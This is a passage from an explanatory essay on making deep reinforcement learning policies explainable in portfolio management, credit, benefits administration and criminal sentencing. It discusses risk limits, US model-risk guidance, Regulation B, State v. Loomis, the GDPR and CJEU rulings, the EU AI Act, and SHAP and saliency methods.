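A risk manager can learn a lot from this description without looking inside the network. The weights always add up to 1 and there is no option to hold cash, so the policy cannot leave a falling market. At best, it can move into the shares that fall least. It can also put all the money into one company. The reward leaves out trading costs, and the state does not include the current holdings, so the policy cannot account for how much it would have to trade to reach the new weights. If it replaced half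 the portfolio every day and each trade cost 0.1% of the amount traded, the costs over a year would consume about 22% of the portfolio and reduce a 35% return to about 5%.

The description does not show how the trained policy behaves. The risk manager still needs to know whether it tends to concentrate its holdings in one industry, how abruptly it changes its positions, and whether it buys or sells when prices drop. The answers affect which limits make sense. A cap on daily trading might hardly matter for a slow policy but could stop a fast one halfway through a change its strategy depends on.

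Limits imposed after training also change the portfolio. If the policy allocates 40% to one company and the risk manager caps each holding at 10%, a rule that played no part in training determines where the other 30% goes. The resulting portfolio is neither the policy's output nor the risk manager's choice. Developers can avoid this by training the policy with the cap in place.

To judge a hedging policy, a risk manager also needs to know what reward it was trained on. In *Deep Hedging* (2019), Hans Buehler and colleagues trained networks on simulated markets to hedge financial contracts, with trading costs included. The bank chooses how to measure risk, for example by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A policy trained on that measure will accept lower profits on ordinary days than one trained on the average across all cases, so a risk manager who doesn't know which measure the developers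 used may mistake caution for failure. She also needs to know what kinds of crash the simulated markets contained.

### How researchers have explained portfolio policies

Guan and Liu wanted to explain why reinforcement learning did better than ordinary prediction. They trained two policies, using the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, on prices from January 2009 to June 2020 and tested them on the following 14 months. For each day, they estimated how much the policy's expected future reward depended on each of the four indicators. They did this with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. They then fitted a simple linear model, using returns that became known only later, to find how much each indicator contributed to the best possible portfolio.

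This gives two sets of four numbers for each day, one from the policy and one from the hindsight model. Guan and Liu calculated the correlation between the two sets and averaged it over the test period. They did this once with the same day's hindsight numbers and once with hindsight numbers averaged over 20 days, to see whether the policies were predicting further ahead. In the 20-day comparison, the average correlation was 0.09 for PPO, 0.078 for A2C and slightly below zero for each of four conventional prediction methods. The conventional methods did better in the one-day comparison. Guan and Liu concluded that the policies traded more profitably because they were better at predicting several steps ahead.

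This evidence is thin, because a correlation of 0.09 is close to zero and each day's figure comes from only four pairs of numbers. Guan and Liu report that the PPO average is statistically significant, but neighbouring 20-day averages share 19 of their 20 days, so the daily figures are far from independent and the test probably overstates the significance. The success to be explained was also modest, since PPO returned 35.0% a year and the Dow Jones index returned 31.2%. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by its variability, were 2.11 and 2.0.

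A risk manager needs to know why the policy moved money into one company on a particular day. Even a much higher correlation would suggest only that the policy was using the right indicators on average. She also could not calculate the comparison in time to act on it, because the hindsight model needs the next 20 days of prices.

De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, set out to explain decisions as the policy makes them. Their PPO policy divides money between cash and five companies (Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony), using four prices for each company from the previous day. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2017, ran it on 2017 to 2018, and applied three post hoc methods:

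- Feature importance ranks the 20 inputs over the whole trading period. Apple's closing price came first, and Apple's prices mattered more on average than those of any other company.
- SHAP divides the difference between one decision and the average decision among the inputs. It showed, for instance, how far Apple's closing price had pushed the holding in Apple up or down on a given day.
- LIME fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour around one decision. In one example the policy put 21% into Apple, and LIME attributed this mainly to recent prices of Visa, Alibaba, Apple and Adobe.

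These methods can explain a decision on a particular day, but the explanations are hard to use. In another example, the policy put 16% into Adobe, and LIME listed Visa and Alibaba prices that had raised the figure and Apple prices that had lowered it. A client reading the list might well assume that the policy had singled out Adobe, but an equal split among five companies and cash would have given it almost the same share, 16.7%.

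De la Rica Escudero and colleagues illustrate how their explanations could help with an imagined investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price increased the holding in Apple. The investor remembers that Alibaba had published good results that day, which lifted technology shares generally, and is reassured that the policy takes account of how markets are connected. But the policy's only inputs were 20 prices, so the link to the news was the investor's own. He could probably have found another explanation if Alibaba's price had reduced the holding instead. He could have tested his explanation by checking whether the policy reacts in the same way to Alibaba's price on days without good news.

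No financial professional tested the explanations in either study. Guan and Liu report no experiment with people, and de la Rica Escudero and colleagues leave the reactions of real investors to future work. Both papers show how to calculate an explanation for a portfolio policy, but neither provides evidence that reading it would help a risk manager set better limits.

De la Rica Escudero and colleagues also describe an earlier system, AlphaStock (2019), whose explanation may be closer to what a risk manager could use. Its developers summarised the whole strategy as buying shares with high long-term growth, low volatility and high intrinsic value that the market had recently undervalued. A risk manager can compare that strategy with the bank's other holdings and ask what would happen if such shares all fell together, but would still have to check that the summary accurately describes the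 policy's trades.

### Whether limits and stress tests make explanations unnecessary

Many people in finance would say that a risk manager doesn't need to understand a trading policy as long as she can measure its profits, limit its positions and switch it off. What happened at the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 supports this view. Faulty software, which didn't use reinforcement learning, sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. That was too fast for anyone to read an explanation, but an automatic limit on orders would have helped.

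European law relies mainly on controls of this kind. Under the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets (MiFID II) and a 2017 regulation that fills in the details, firms that trade by algorithm must test their algorithms, block orders that exceed set prices or sizes, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and supervisors can ask for a description of the strategy. But a firm can meet these requirements without explaining individual trades.

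American supervisors have been asking similar questions. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners were asking banks about "kill switches", human oversight and limits on how AI systems behave. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An audit trail records what a system did and on what inputs, so investigators can examine a decision later, but it doesn't contain the reasons for the decision.

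The usual reply is that profits and losses provide little evidence about rare market conditions. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance each month of losing most of its money. The chance that a 14-month test like Guan and Liu's contains no such month is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. Over the eleven and a half years of their training data, the chance is still about 25%. The Dow Jones index never fell more than 8.9% from its peak during their test period, so the results provide almost no evidence of how the policies would behave in a crash.

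Limits work in a crash, but they can be expensive. A loss limit might force the bank to sell when few people are buying. If a risk manager switches off a hedging policy, the bank still has the contracts it was hedging, and somebody has to manage them by hand during the crash.

Stress tests address rare conditions directly. In an ordinary stress test, the bank calculates what its current holdings would lose if, say, all share prices fell by 30%. A policy changes its holdings as prices fall, so the bank has to invent a sequence of days, calculate all 1,020 inputs for each day and let the policy respond. If the policy trades on a large scale, its own selling will also push prices down. There are endless possible sequences, and the test covers only the ones somebody thought to try.

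An explanation could help a risk manager choose what to test. If it suggests that a policy reduces risk by picking shares that have not recently moved together, she has a good reason to test a crash in which everything falls at once. She doesn't have to trust the explanation, because the test will show how the policy responds, and she will have lost only an afternoon if the explanation was wrong.

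Explanations could plausibly help risk managers find a policy's weaknesses, but this has not been shown. A computer can also search thousands of simulated crashes for the ones in which the policy loses the most, without using an explanation. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues found that the importance of the inputs varied with the state of the market, so an explanation based on calm months may not hold in a panic. To test whether explanations help, researchers could give risk managers a policy with a hidden weakness, show the explanation to half of them and compare how many in each group find the weakness before it costs money.

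For now, the objection seems right about priorities. A bank that had to choose between a kill switch and a set of SHAP charts should take the kill switch. But someone has to decide when to use it. They can't tell from a 5% loss alone whether it was an ordinary bad week or the first sign that the policy is in conditions it never learned to handle.

### Model-risk guidance

Bank supervisors also review how banks build and check their models. In the United States, the main document used to be SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it in April with their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

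The agencies describe three main ways to check a model: examining whether its design makes sense, comparing its outputs with real-world results, and monitoring it as conditions change. Explanations fall under the first. Where it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank could therefore justify a portfolio policy by comparing it with a simpler strategy. An obvious comparison for Guan and Liu's policies is the index, which they only narrowly beat.

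The agencies also expect "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough authority to get it changed. Explanations might help most here, since it is difficult for experts to criticize a model when all they have is 1,020 inputs and a list of weights. The agencies also ask banks to consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions. If a bank's trading policies all react to the same few prices, they may all sell on the same day, and separate limits on each policy would not reveal this in advance.

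The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew 1997 examination advice on credit scoring.

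It is unclear how far the guidance covers policies learned by deep reinforcement learning. The guidance applies to models that turn data into "quantitative estimates", including some AI models, but excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI. A policy that suggests portfolio weights to a human manager seems to fit that description of a model. If the same network places the orders itself, a bank could reasonably call it agentic.

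In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework covers market activities as well as lending. Examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how freely the system can act. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

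The OCC's spring 2026 risk report listed lack of explainability among the governance challenges of advanced AI (Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). But the OCC treats explanation as one way to manage the risk from opacity, so a bank can partly compensate for an opaque system by restricting what it can do.

A 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, argues for a similar trade-off. *Managing Explanations*, by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, warns that post hoc explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors may have to accept less explainable models where these perform better, provided that banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, one safeguard would be a floor on the result. This approach works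 well when a supervisor can identify the dangerous errors in advance, but a capital floor does not help an applicant who has been refused a loan.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders, whatever technology they use, to tell applicants why they took "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* explains that Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons to be named and specific.

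The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give reasons for adverse credit decisions even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if it was not the real one.

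*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) online library, records that the Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. According to NCLC's summary of the withdrawal notice (2025), the Bureau did not question the documents' content. Its stated policy was to stop issuing guidance.

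The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. The Bureau separately amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. Lenders must still give specific reasons, and a lender that uses its algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not doing so is taking a legal risk. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the explainability score in the OCC's new framework also depends on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet obligations such as giving these reasons. In Europe, court rulings under data protection law have given people rights to information about automated credit scores.

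Picking the principal reasons is harder than it sounds, even for a model anybody can read. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, higher points are better and the applicant needed 195:

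| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Share of available credit in use | 30 | 50 | 58 |
| Late payments | 40 | 48 | 46 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Total | 150 | 198 | 201 |

The first method gives a short credit history as the main reason, with a gap of 25 points. The second gives using too much of the available credit, with a gap of 28. Both reasons are true, and the difference matters to the applicant, who can pay down a credit card this month but can't lengthen his credit history. A deep network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender first has to estimate them with a method such as SHAP, which also requires choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

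Reinforcement learning fits credit better after the loan begins, when the lender makes repeated decisions about the same customer. In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, Sherly Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained a policy to decide whether to raise a cardholder's limit or leave it alone. The reward was expected profit, which balanced the revenue from lending more against the money set aside for losses. They tested the policy only in simulation, using historical data from a Latin American app company.

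A policy rewarded for profit can make decisions that are awkward to explain to customers. A customer who pays off her card every month is a low risk but earns the lender little interest, so the policy might refuse her a higher limit because she is unprofitable. A letter that gave credit risk as the reason would then be false. The policy might also keep her limit low now because it is likely to raise it after another six months of payments. In that case the most useful advice would be to wait, which a ranking of her characteristics would not include.

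A customer whose credit limit stays the same may not be entitled to a reason. Under Regulation B, a lender takes adverse action if it refuses her request for a higher limit, but not if it leaves the limit alone when she has not asked. In 2010 Naoki Abe and colleagues described a reinforcement learning system that New York State's tax department used to choose the next step in recovering each debt, such as making a phone call or seizing assets. A lender could use the same approach for consumer debts, and Regulation B does not count steps taken over an account in default as adverse action either. American lenders therefore have the clearest duty to give reasons when they approve or refuse a new loan, where they are least likely to use a learned policy.

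## Law: giving reasons and the right to an explanation

An American lender can refuse a loan for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, as long as it names the reason. Judges and officials must also show that the law allows what they decided. They rarely use deep reinforcement learning, so the law on explaining algorithms comes mostly from disputes about risk scores and credit scores. Much of it would apply equally to a learned policy, but a policy makes a series of connected decisions, and the existing rules fit those less well.

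### Why legal decisions need reasons

Suppose a judge sends a man to prison partly because of his 12 earlier arrests. If three were somebody else's, he can correct the mistake only if he knows the judge counted them. An appeal court usually checks whether the judge used the right facts and law rather than deciding the sentence afresh, and for that it needs a record of her reasoning. In Wisconsin, a judge misuses her discretion if she passes sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process", a 1971 standard repeated in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

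Reasons also let people compare cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a judge refuses a man probation because he broke his parole five times, she has committed herself, at least loosely, to refusing it to the next person with that record unless she can point to a difference. If she only announces the sentence, the next defendant has no stated reason to hold her to.

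An accurate account of what caused a decision may still fail to justify it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare claimants automated demands for repayment, is a good example because its arithmetic was simple. A claimant might have earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt spread her annual income evenly, so she appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming. She could follow this calculation and see exactly where the debt came from. But her entitlement depended on what she had earned in each fortnight, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

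Judges can also give good reasons that were not what moved them, and appeal courts generally review the reasons on the record without investigating the judge's psychology. But unlike a chart of important variables, a judge's stated reasons bind her. This is a reason to treat the two differently, even though doing so may look like the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize. An official who adopts a policy's recommendation can bind herself in the same way by giving her own reasons, because she must then be able to defend the decision on those grounds.

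### What courts and agencies use

The best-known algorithms in criminal courts predict what a defendant will do. When deciding bail, many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which uses published weights to add up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Risk scores have also spread to sentencing. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, by 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments, and Indiana's highest court had encouraged judges to use them.

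Lawyers and court staff also use language models for research and drafting. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and later told a senator that their staff had used AI to help prepare the orders. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the quality of the answers rather than on what later happens to a defendant.

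Recent court rules deal mainly with this kind of use. California's Rule 10.430 required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 2025, covering matters such as confidentiality and accuracy. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to the reliability standard for expert testimony. That standard tests whether a method is reliable, not whether a defendant can understand it. The draft rule also would not cover risk scores at sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence generally do not apply.

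The nearest exceptions are two systems from public administration, neither of which used a deep network. One is the debt-collection system at New York State's tax department, and the other is Eva, which Greece used in the summer of 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. It divided tests between types of traveller with high estimated infection rates and types about which there was little data, so a traveller might have to take a test mainly because Greece wanted to learn about people like him.

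Learned policies could spread further in law because many legal decisions are made in sequence, which is the kind of problem reinforcement learning was designed for. A probation service, for example, sets reporting requirements, drug tests and electronic monitoring, then changes them depending on how the person behaves. The Wisconsin court lists all three among the decisions that a risk score may inform. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, also allows for such systems by including "AI systems that learn from their environment" in a list of technologies that outside assessors may be approved to check.

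### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high for pretrial risk, risk of any new offence and risk of violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

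Loomis could see his three scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could not see how COMPAS weighted this information, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that courts did not know the weighting either, or even whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how the program used sex. Loomis claimed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each man's result with those of other men.

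The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence unanimously. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his record and argue that the scores were wrong, and that he and the judge had seen the same report. But it limited what judges may do with the scores:

- They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision.
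- The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence.
- Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.

The court called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. A sentence may be meant to punish someone for what he did, and a forecast of what he might do next does not affect how much punishment he deserves. Even a perfectly accurate and fully explained score would not justify extra years as punishment.

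The court's reasoning on secrecy is less convincing. Checking the answers protects a defendant against errors in his record but not against errors in the formula. If COMPAS gave arrests twice the weight they should have, the score could be wrong even if every answer was correct. The court also held that considering sex made the scores more accurate, although nobody had established how COMPAS took sex into account.

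Requiring independent reasons also has a weakness, because nobody can test whether a judge would have given the same sentence without the score. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Anyone with access to COMPAS could change an answer and run it again, but a judge's decision can't be rerun that way. The score may only have reassured the judge, but if it changed the sentence, the other reasons leave out part of why Loomis went to prison.

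Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of any such tool on the record. She also cited a 2014 study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that result holds up, Wisconsin could have used an equally accurate formula that Loomis could read.

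Critics thought the safeguards were too weak. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argues that written warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because the warnings mention criticisms without indicating how serious they are, and judges face pressure to use the scores. The case gives some support to this worry, since the court upheld the sentencing judge's decision even though he had not seen the new warnings when he cited the scores. According to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

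### The dispute over the GDPR

Europeans have argued over whether people have a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

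Neither article mentions an explanation of the individual decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people could claim only general information about how a system works. They pointed out that the GDPR uses the same words for what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person receiving it, and should therefore help them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

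The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since largely sided with Selbst and Powles. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could have given her the information she wanted, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the CJEU relied here on the German court's description that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

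This makes a system's legal status depend partly on how people use it. If doctors rejected half of a policy's recommended doses, the recommendations would probably not count as automated decisions. If doctors followed nearly all of them, a patient could argue that the recommendations were automated decisions. The argument might fail, because the CJEU was considering scores sold by one company to another, not advice to a doctor who examines the patient. If it succeeded, doctors' heavy reliance on the policy, which a developer might report as a success, would bring stricter legal duties.

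### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

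The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data it used. The description must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough. A complicated calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a law firm's article, summarises the duty as explaining the algorithm rather than disclosing it.

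The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with two more years at your present address, you would have passed". The CJEU left the Austrian court to decide whether that would be enough.

The words "actually applied" in effect require post hoc explanations to be faithful. A wrong reason from a decision tree that imitates the model would not meet this requirement, though the woman would struggle to detect the error. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU did not adopt his list as the minimum.

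Instead, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. The GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, which falls under a separate directive, but a similar procedure in Wisconsin would at least have given the justices the information they were asking for.

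### The EU AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if an official makes a real decision after seeing a system's output. The EU AI Act covers many such cases. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or help judges research and apply the law. Software classed as a high-risk medical device is also included.

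Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to override or stop them and to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. These articles help end users and their employers, while Article 86 lets affected persons ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies even if a human took the decision, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

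Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, benefits and justice. A sepsis policy would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I. The hospital would therefore get the information Article 13 requires, but the patient's family could not use Article 86 to ask about the dose.

The amending law delayed much of this. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 were due to begin applying in August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products in Annex I.

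It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The European Parliament and Council postponed only the part of the Act that contains the duties on high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them. Article 86 is in a different part, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But an organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Act will also generally not apply to high-risk systems already in use when the new duties begin unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court or benefits office that keeps an old system unchanged could therefore have several more years before it has to explain anything under the Act.

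### Explaining a series of decisions

Both CJEU cases were about a single score. To see how the rules might apply to a policy, imagine a housing benefit office that uses one to manage payments without an official reviewing each case, and has the legal authorisation this requires. Each month the policy either requests payslips from a claimant while continuing to pay, suspends payment until the payslips arrive, or does nothing. The office subtracts from the policy's reward any money it pays out wrongly and €40 each time staff have to handle a file.

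A woman who receives €500 a month changes employer. In the office's past data, one in five such claimants was no longer entitled to anything. They took three months to send payslips if payment continued and one month if it stopped. The Q-values, ignoring the discount, are:

Ask for payslips: −(0.2 × 500 × 3) − 40 = −340

Suspend payment: −40

Doing nothing scores worse than either, so the policy suspends payment, even though she is four times as likely to be entitled as not. Suspension has the higher value because people send payslips faster when they need the rent. The reward leaves out the money withheld from people who are entitled to it. Counting that money in the same way would add 0.8 × 500 = €400 to the cost of suspending, bringing its value to −440, and the policy would ask for payslips instead. A deep Q-network would output only the totals, so the office might not know any of this.

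Suppose the office sends her a list of the features that mattered most, headed by her new employer and the 14 months since anyone last checked her income. She learns which data counted, as the CJEU requires, and can object if she never changed jobs. But the office could have asked for payslips on the same facts, so the list does not explain why it stopped paying her instead. She will probably assume the office thinks she earns too much. The list therefore seems unlikely to count as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

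A counterfactual such as "If we had checked your income within the past year, your payments would have continued" would come closer to what the CJEU suggested. The office can test this by changing one number and running the policy again. But the policy itself decided each month not to check her income. If it had checked, other entries in her file might be different too, so the altered file may describe a history that could not have happened. She also can't do anything about the missed check now. "If you send payslips by the 20th, we will resume payment next month" would help her more, but it predicts the policy's next decision and could turn out false if the office retrains the policy before then.

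The office could also summarise the policy: "We suspend payment when income may have changed and we have not checked it for a year, because people then send payslips sooner. We usually resume payment within a month." This tells her the purpose of the suspension and lets her challenge the rule itself. A court can also ask whether the office treats similar claimants alike. However, a summary that is accurate for most claimants may be wrong for her, and it does not tell her what data the office holds about her.

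An office that gave her an accurate summary, her own data, a tested counterfactual and a plain statement of the reward would have a good case under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Neither CJEU judgment settles whether she could also ask about the earlier months when the policy took no action on her file.

The office might still lose in court. If benefit law allows it to suspend payment only when it has evidence that a claimant is not entitled to it, wanting to speed up the paperwork is not a lawful reason, even if the office explains it faithfully. Because the summary would reveal that reason, an office worried about appeals would have a motive to send the list of features, which would hide it.

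## How a deep reinforcement learning policy is explained

The benefits office could have sent its claimant a list of features, a counterfactual or a summary of the policy. Developers produce these with different methods, each of which answers only one question. Some methods only require running the trained policy on altered inputs, while others require its Q-values, its training data or a change to its training.

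| Question | Method | What it needs | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in this case mattered? | Feature attribution | The policy, run on altered inputs | A score for each reading |
| Why this and not that? | Reward decomposition or a causal model | Rewards split by type, or a causal diagram | Reasons for and against an option |
| What would change the advice? | Counterfactual states | The policy and a search program | An altered case with different advice |
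| What did it learn from? | Influence estimates or similar cases | The training records | Past patients |
| What does it expect next? | Outcome forecasts | A model of what follows each action | A predicted course |
| How does it behave in general? | Summaries or distillation | The policy's choices in many states, usually with Q-values | Selected moments or a decision tree |

### What in this case mattered?

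Feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in a decision, as the SHAP charts did for portfolio policies. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, apply it to policies by treating the readings in one state as the team:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

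Here φᵢ is the score of reading i, n is the number of readings, and the sum runs over every group C that leaves out reading i. v(C) is the policy's average output when only the readings in C are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when reading i is also known. Weighting by the first bracket averages these changes over every order in which one could learn the readings.

Suppose a policy has two inputs, blood pressure and lactate. Its probability of recommending a vasopressor is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.50 with blood pressure alone, 0.40 with lactate alone and 0.80 with both. Blood pressure adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.30. Lactate adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its score is 0.20. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. A set of 48 readings can form about 280 trillion groups, so programs usually estimate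 the scores from a sample.

v(C) is hard to compute because a network that takes 48 numbers cannot run on 20. A developer can fill the gaps with readings from other patients, but this can create impossible patients, such as one whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic, and the network's output for them may be meaningless. Qian and colleagues use a version of the formula that averages over states that the policy encounters and that match the known readings. This avoids impossible patients but can attribute influence to an input the network ignores. If creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, tends to rise with lactate, knowing the creatinine changes the average output even when only lactate affects the network's choice.

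A saliency map displays attribution scores on the input itself, for example by shading the squares of a chessboard. To make one, a program typically removes or blurs one feature at a time and compares the Q-values before and after. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) noticed that existing maps highlighted pieces irrelevant to the move being explained. In one position, the best move used a bishop to trap two black pieces and had nothing to do with White's queen. The maps highlighted the queen anyway, because removing it lowers the Q-value of every move.

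Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

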